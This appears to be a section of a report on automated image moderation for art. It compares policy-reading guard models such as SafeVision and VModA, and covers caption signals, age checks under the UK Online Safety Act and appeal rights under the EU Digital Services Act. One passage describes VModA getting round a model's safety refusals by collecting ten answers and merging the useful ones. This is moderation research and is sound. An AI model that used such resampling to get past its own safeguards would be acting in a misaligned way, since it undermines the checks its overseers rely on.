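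A common fault was relying too much on what a picture showed. The model linked trees and forests with Romanticism much more strongly than the historians did. A moderation model with the same fault might treat a reclining woman on a velvet couch as evidence that an image is a painting, and so apply the more lenient threshold for paintings to a pornographic photograph with that pose.

The study compared artistic movements, which are often hard to tell apart. The historians agreed only moderately on style, with a kappa of 0.52. Separating photographs from paintings is probably easier, and the models did well on a set of five very distinct artistic styles. Photorealistic drawings and AI-generated pictures would still be difficult to classify, and the platform would need a rule for them.

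### Guard models that read a written policy

Developers can train a detector on the kinds of image it misjudges, as PerspectiveVision's developers did, but they may have to retrain it when the rules change. A guard model that takes the written policy as input along with each image avoids this retraining, and the policy can specify how to treat each style.

#### SafeVision

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, describe an 8-billion-parameter guard model built on the open vision-language model InternVL2.5. It can return a label alone, or read a list of categories and return a label with a short reason. During training, it answered six kinds of question about each picture. In one, the researchers removed the correct category's definition from the policy, and the model had to decline to answer instead of using a label it had memorised. In a small experiment, accuracy was 80% after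 training on all six kinds and 63% after training on only the standard moderation question.

One of the policies in their tests puts paintings, sculptures and "art pieces depicting an exposed person" in its "Normal" category, and sexually explicit cartoons in a separate category, "Adult Cartoon". A platform could therefore allow the museum's nude and still restrict pornographic animation.

The table compares SafeVision with GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues built both VisionHarm collections, and SafeVision trained on part of VisionHarm-T.

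| | SafeVision | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on VisionHarm-T | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy on VisionHarm-C | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy on *UnsafeBench* | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Harmless images flagged, VisionHarm-C | 3.3% | 22.0% |
| Harmless images flagged, *UnsafeBench* | 16.3% | 6.9% |
| Seconds per image | 0.3 | 5.0 |

SafeVision's large lead almost disappears on *UnsafeBench*, which a different team built. It caught more unsafe images there than GPT-4o did, but it also flagged more than twice as many harmless ones. SafeVision's results on its developers' own image collections therefore probably overstate how well it would work on a platform.

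Its speed is a clearer advantage. Each copy processes about 190 images a minute, so five could keep up with Bluesky's average of 840. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The "Adult Cartoon" category is a useful idea, but there is little evidence for it so far, as only 71 of the 2,863 images in VisionHarm-C have that label. The category also covers only sexual content, so it would not help with the massacre cartoon or the rat caricature.

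A badly written policy can also cause overblocking, even if the model follows it well. VisionHarm-T treats "Political" as a harmful category and defines it to include political cartoons and memes. A model that applied this definition perfectly would flag the Colombian police cartoon. Xu and colleagues based their categories partly on the usage policies of image generators, which may refuse political pictures for reasons that do not apply to a social network.

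#### Whether models follow a changed policy

To show that SafeVision follows instructions, Xu and colleagues gave it a nude artwork under two policies, one that classed nude art as adult content and one that classed it as normal. SafeVision followed both, while GPT-4o and a larger version of InternVL2.5 did not. This is the right kind of test, but it used only one picture.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) extends the idea to 265 images. Each image appears with an average of 7.55 prompts containing different policies, and 262 of the images are allowed under at least one policy and blocked under another. A model that gives an image the same label under every policy must therefore make mistakes on nearly every image. The method resembles the benign confounders in Hateful Memes, except that the image stays the same and the policy changes.

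Larger models did better on this test but still had trouble adapting to the policy. The researchers narrowed the gap by training a model on matched pairs of prompts where one policy allows a picture and the other blocks it. The same training could use pairs of policies that differ only in how they treat drawings.

Other recent systems also take the policy as an input. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model first to understand what unsafe pictures show, then to apply policies to them. It reports better results across changing policies than earlier methods that trained models directly on labels. *SingGuard* (2026) covers conversations with AI assistants as well as pictures, so the model can consider a user's request when it judges an image.

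#### VModA

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, take a different approach that needs no training. Their system guides an existing vision-language model through a series of checks:

1. It sharpens the picture, enlarges regions that contain people or objects, and extracts any text.
2. It asks the model whether the text, the whole picture or any enlarged region breaks a given rule.
3. If nothing does, it asks the model to describe the objects, then what is happening, then any symbolism or metaphor. It checks each description against the rule.
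4. A separate language model reviews the text and all three descriptions together.

The prompt has one slot for the rule and another for the type of image. A platform could write "oil painting" or "cartoon" in the second slot, but the researchers tested it only with broad descriptions such as "school scene" and "meme".

The table shows accuracy for two of the four models they tested, first when they asked the model directly and then with VModA.

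| | GPT-4o: directly | GPT-4o: VModA | MiniCPM-V: directly | MiniCPM-V: VModA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 92.7% | 98.5% | 49.0% | 96.2% |
| Hateful Memes | 63.1% | 68.8% | 53.9% | 69.7% |
| COVID-19 memes | 65.8% | 74.4% | 43.8% | 67.0% |

The 98.5% figure may be too high. The reported precision and recall are both 0.967, which would give an accuracy of 96.7% if half the test set was pornography.

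MiniCPM-V's safety training often made it refuse to discuss pornographic pictures at all, and refusals caused about three-quarters of its errors on them. Its huge improvement came from VModA, which can get around most refusals by collecting ten answers to the same question and using another model to combine the useful ones. The smaller gains on memes suggest that describing a picture step by step helps less when the difficulty is interpreting a joke.

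Bao and colleagues also tested whether changing the rule changes VModA's verdicts. Using GPT-4o, VModA flagged 95.0% of pictures of school bullying under a strict rule against any aggression in schools, compared with 67.8% of the same pictures under a rule meant for violent protests. The stricter rule therefore had the intended effect, but the set contained no harmless pictures, so the test could not measure false alarms.

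VModA blocks a picture if any of its checks finds a violation, so false alarms can add up. If seven independent checks each wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pictures, together they would flag 13%. In the pornography test, the MiniCPM-V version caught nearly all the pornographic pictures but wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. In a trial on 817 memes from the site Memedroid, the GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V versions flagged the same 337 memes, and annotators confirmed 259 of those as hateful, so almost a quarter of the shared flags were wrong.

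The process also takes a lot of computation. Harmless pictures, the most common kind of upload, need the most because they have to pass every check, and some checks require ten answers. Bao and colleagues give no time per image but acknowledge that the underlying model's speed may limit efficiency. A platform might use VModA only for pictures that a faster classifier cannot label with confidence.

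### Captions, accounts and museum collections

When an image is ambiguous, its caption, the account that posted it or a museum's records may help classify it correctly. Suppose a classifier rates a nude as equally likely to be art or pornography, and the caption gives a title, a medium and a museum's name. If 40% of nude art posts but only 1% of pornographic posts have such captions, the odds become 40 to 1 in favour of art.

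People who post pornography can copy the format once they learn about this. If 20% of pornographic posts have museum-style captions, the odds fall to 2 to 1, and even a genuine caption becomes much weaker evidence.

Don't Delete Art's *A Gallery of Art Censored by Social Media Platforms* suggests that platforms verify the accounts of artists and arts organisations and "subject them to a different level of algorithmic scrutiny". Verification could help because a museum's official account is harder to forge than a caption. It could also protect artists like the sculptor Jago, who reported about ten restrictions on artistic nudes. Leniency should probably apply to nudity but not to hate, since a professional artist can draw a racist caricature.

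Verification could also favour artists who are already established. According to Don't Delete Art, moderation especially harms emerging artists, those living under repressive regimes and those without a museum or gallery to represent them. These artists would struggle to prove their status if a platform asked for a record of exhibitions, and some might be afraid to give their legal name. A platform could accept a long record of posting original work instead, but newcomers would have to build that record under the stricter rules.

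Museums could also give platforms digital fingerprints of the works in their collections. Meta already has an "ignore" bank for harmless pictures, and a similar bank of known artworks could protect a Courbet or a Rubens no matter who posts it. Faking a painting's fingerprint would be much harder than copying its caption. However, a visitor's photograph taken at an angle might not match, and the bank wouldn't protect new work by living artists.

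### Warnings, age limits and reduced reach

A platform that is unsure whether a picture is harmful can put it behind a warning, restrict it to adults or show it to fewer people, instead of removing it or leaving it in full view. Each mistake then does less damage, but the platform may restrict many more pictures.

In the invented example, the platform could remove artworks that score 0.90 or more and put those between 0.50 and 0.89 behind a warning. If there were no disguised photographs, only 4 pornographic artworks would remain in full view, instead of 20. But the warnings would cover 280 harmless artworks, or 29% of all the harmless ones, as well as 16 pornographic ones.

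The best response also depends on how a picture does harm. A warning makes sense for a gory painting because it lets viewers avoid the shock. It does little about the rat caricature, which is just as insulting to anyone who clicks through. A platform could limit how many people see the caricature, though one whose rules ban such pictures would have good reason to remove it.

#### Goya behind an age check

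Britain's Online Safety Act is an example of age limits applied to art. The Act requires online services to protect people under 18 from harmful and age-inappropriate content, and should be fully implemented by mid-2027, according to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026). Its child safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025.

Within days, X had restricted access in Britain to a post showing Francisco de Goya's *Saturn Devouring His Son*, a nineteenth-century painting of a god eating one of his children. Reason (2025) reports that the restriction applied until X had verified a user's age. In its standard notice, X told users that it was "temporarily restricting access to this content until X estimates your age" because of local laws.

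The painting is extremely gruesome, so a warning or an age limit is easier to defend than deletion. A classifier might have mistaken it for real gore, or X's rules might not have made an exception for paintings. In either case, adults also lost access until X had estimated their age, and Columbia Journalism Review points out that age checks affect them as well as children.

Other restrictions were too broad. BBC Verify's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* found that X and Reddit had restricted posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, as well as footage of a parliamentary debate. One video showed a man searching through rubble in Gaza for his family, and it contained no bodies or graphic images. X removed the warning from that video after BBC journalists asked about it.

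The examples do not show how often age checks hide art. The New Arab's *Gaza posts blocked on social media under UK Online Safety Act, report finds* notes that the number of restricted posts is unclear. BBC Verify's examples came from X and Reddit because those platforms label age-restricted posts. Meta uses special profiles for teenagers instead, which makes its restrictions harder for outsiders to find.

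Companies have a financial reason to restrict too much, since fines under the Online Safety Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act contains some protection against this. Irandoost and Parry explain in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation* that services must let users complain about restrictions by automated systems and about incorrect age assessments. Services must also give particular regard to lawful free expression when they design safety measures. These duties help only if users know that a restriction exists and the service corrects its mistakes.

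### Notice and appeal

An appeal can give a platform information that its detector lacked, such as an artist's explanation of a work. For this to happen, the artist has to know about the restriction and the reason for it. Don't Delete Art therefore wants platforms to notify users whenever they remove a post or reduce its reach, including in search results and hashtags. Each notice should include:

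- the post and the rule that the platform thinks it broke
- whether software, a user report or a government prompted the decision
- exactly what the platform did to the post or account
- whether the user risks losing the account
- how to appeal.

The group also wants users to be able to submit new information and get an answer within seven days from someone who did not make the original decision. Users should be able to turn to an independent body as a last resort. Suspended users should keep access to notices and appeals, which matters in cases like Emma Shapiro's, where the platform deletes a whole account.

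#### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to do much of this. Under Article 17, a platform must give users a statement of reasons when it removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The platform must describe the facts behind the decision, disclose whether it used automation and explain how to challenge the decision. An artist could then learn whether a classifier flagged a painting, although a vague reason such as "adult nudity" would not show what the classifier got wrong.

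Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so appeals can reduce underblocking as well as overblocking. For example, someone who recognises the antisemitic meaning of a cartoon can explain it to a reviewer who missed it.

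Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, as Shapiro's lawyers did. The body normally has 90 days to decide, longer than the seven days Don't Delete Art wants for a platform's own appeals. Users pay little or nothing, so an artist who can't afford a lawsuit can still get an outside opinion. But the decision isn't binding, so a platform that disagrees can keep the work offline.

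#### How many mistakes appeals can correct

On Instagram in the first half of 2025, more than half of the complaints about nudity removals led to a restoration, but users made only about 21 complaints for every 100 removals. At that rate, users would appeal against about 28 of the 132 wrongful flags under the single threshold in the invented example. Even if all 28 appeals succeeded, the other 104 pictures would stay down. Separate thresholds would have prevented 80 of the 132 wrongful flags, but would have let through more pornographic artworks. Artists may appeal more often than other users, so appeals could correct more of the wrongful flags than this estimate suggests.

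Platforms can also use the results of appeals to prevent later mistakes. Counting successful appeals can reveal wrong entries in a match bank. It can also reveal a badly set threshold. If most appeals over paintings in a certain score range succeed, the threshold for paintings is probably too low. To detect this, reviewers would have to record each picture's depiction style and the reason for reversing the decision. The platform would also need to check a random sample of pictures that drew no appeals, including ones it left up, because artists' appeals can't show how much disguised pornography a higher threshold would let through.
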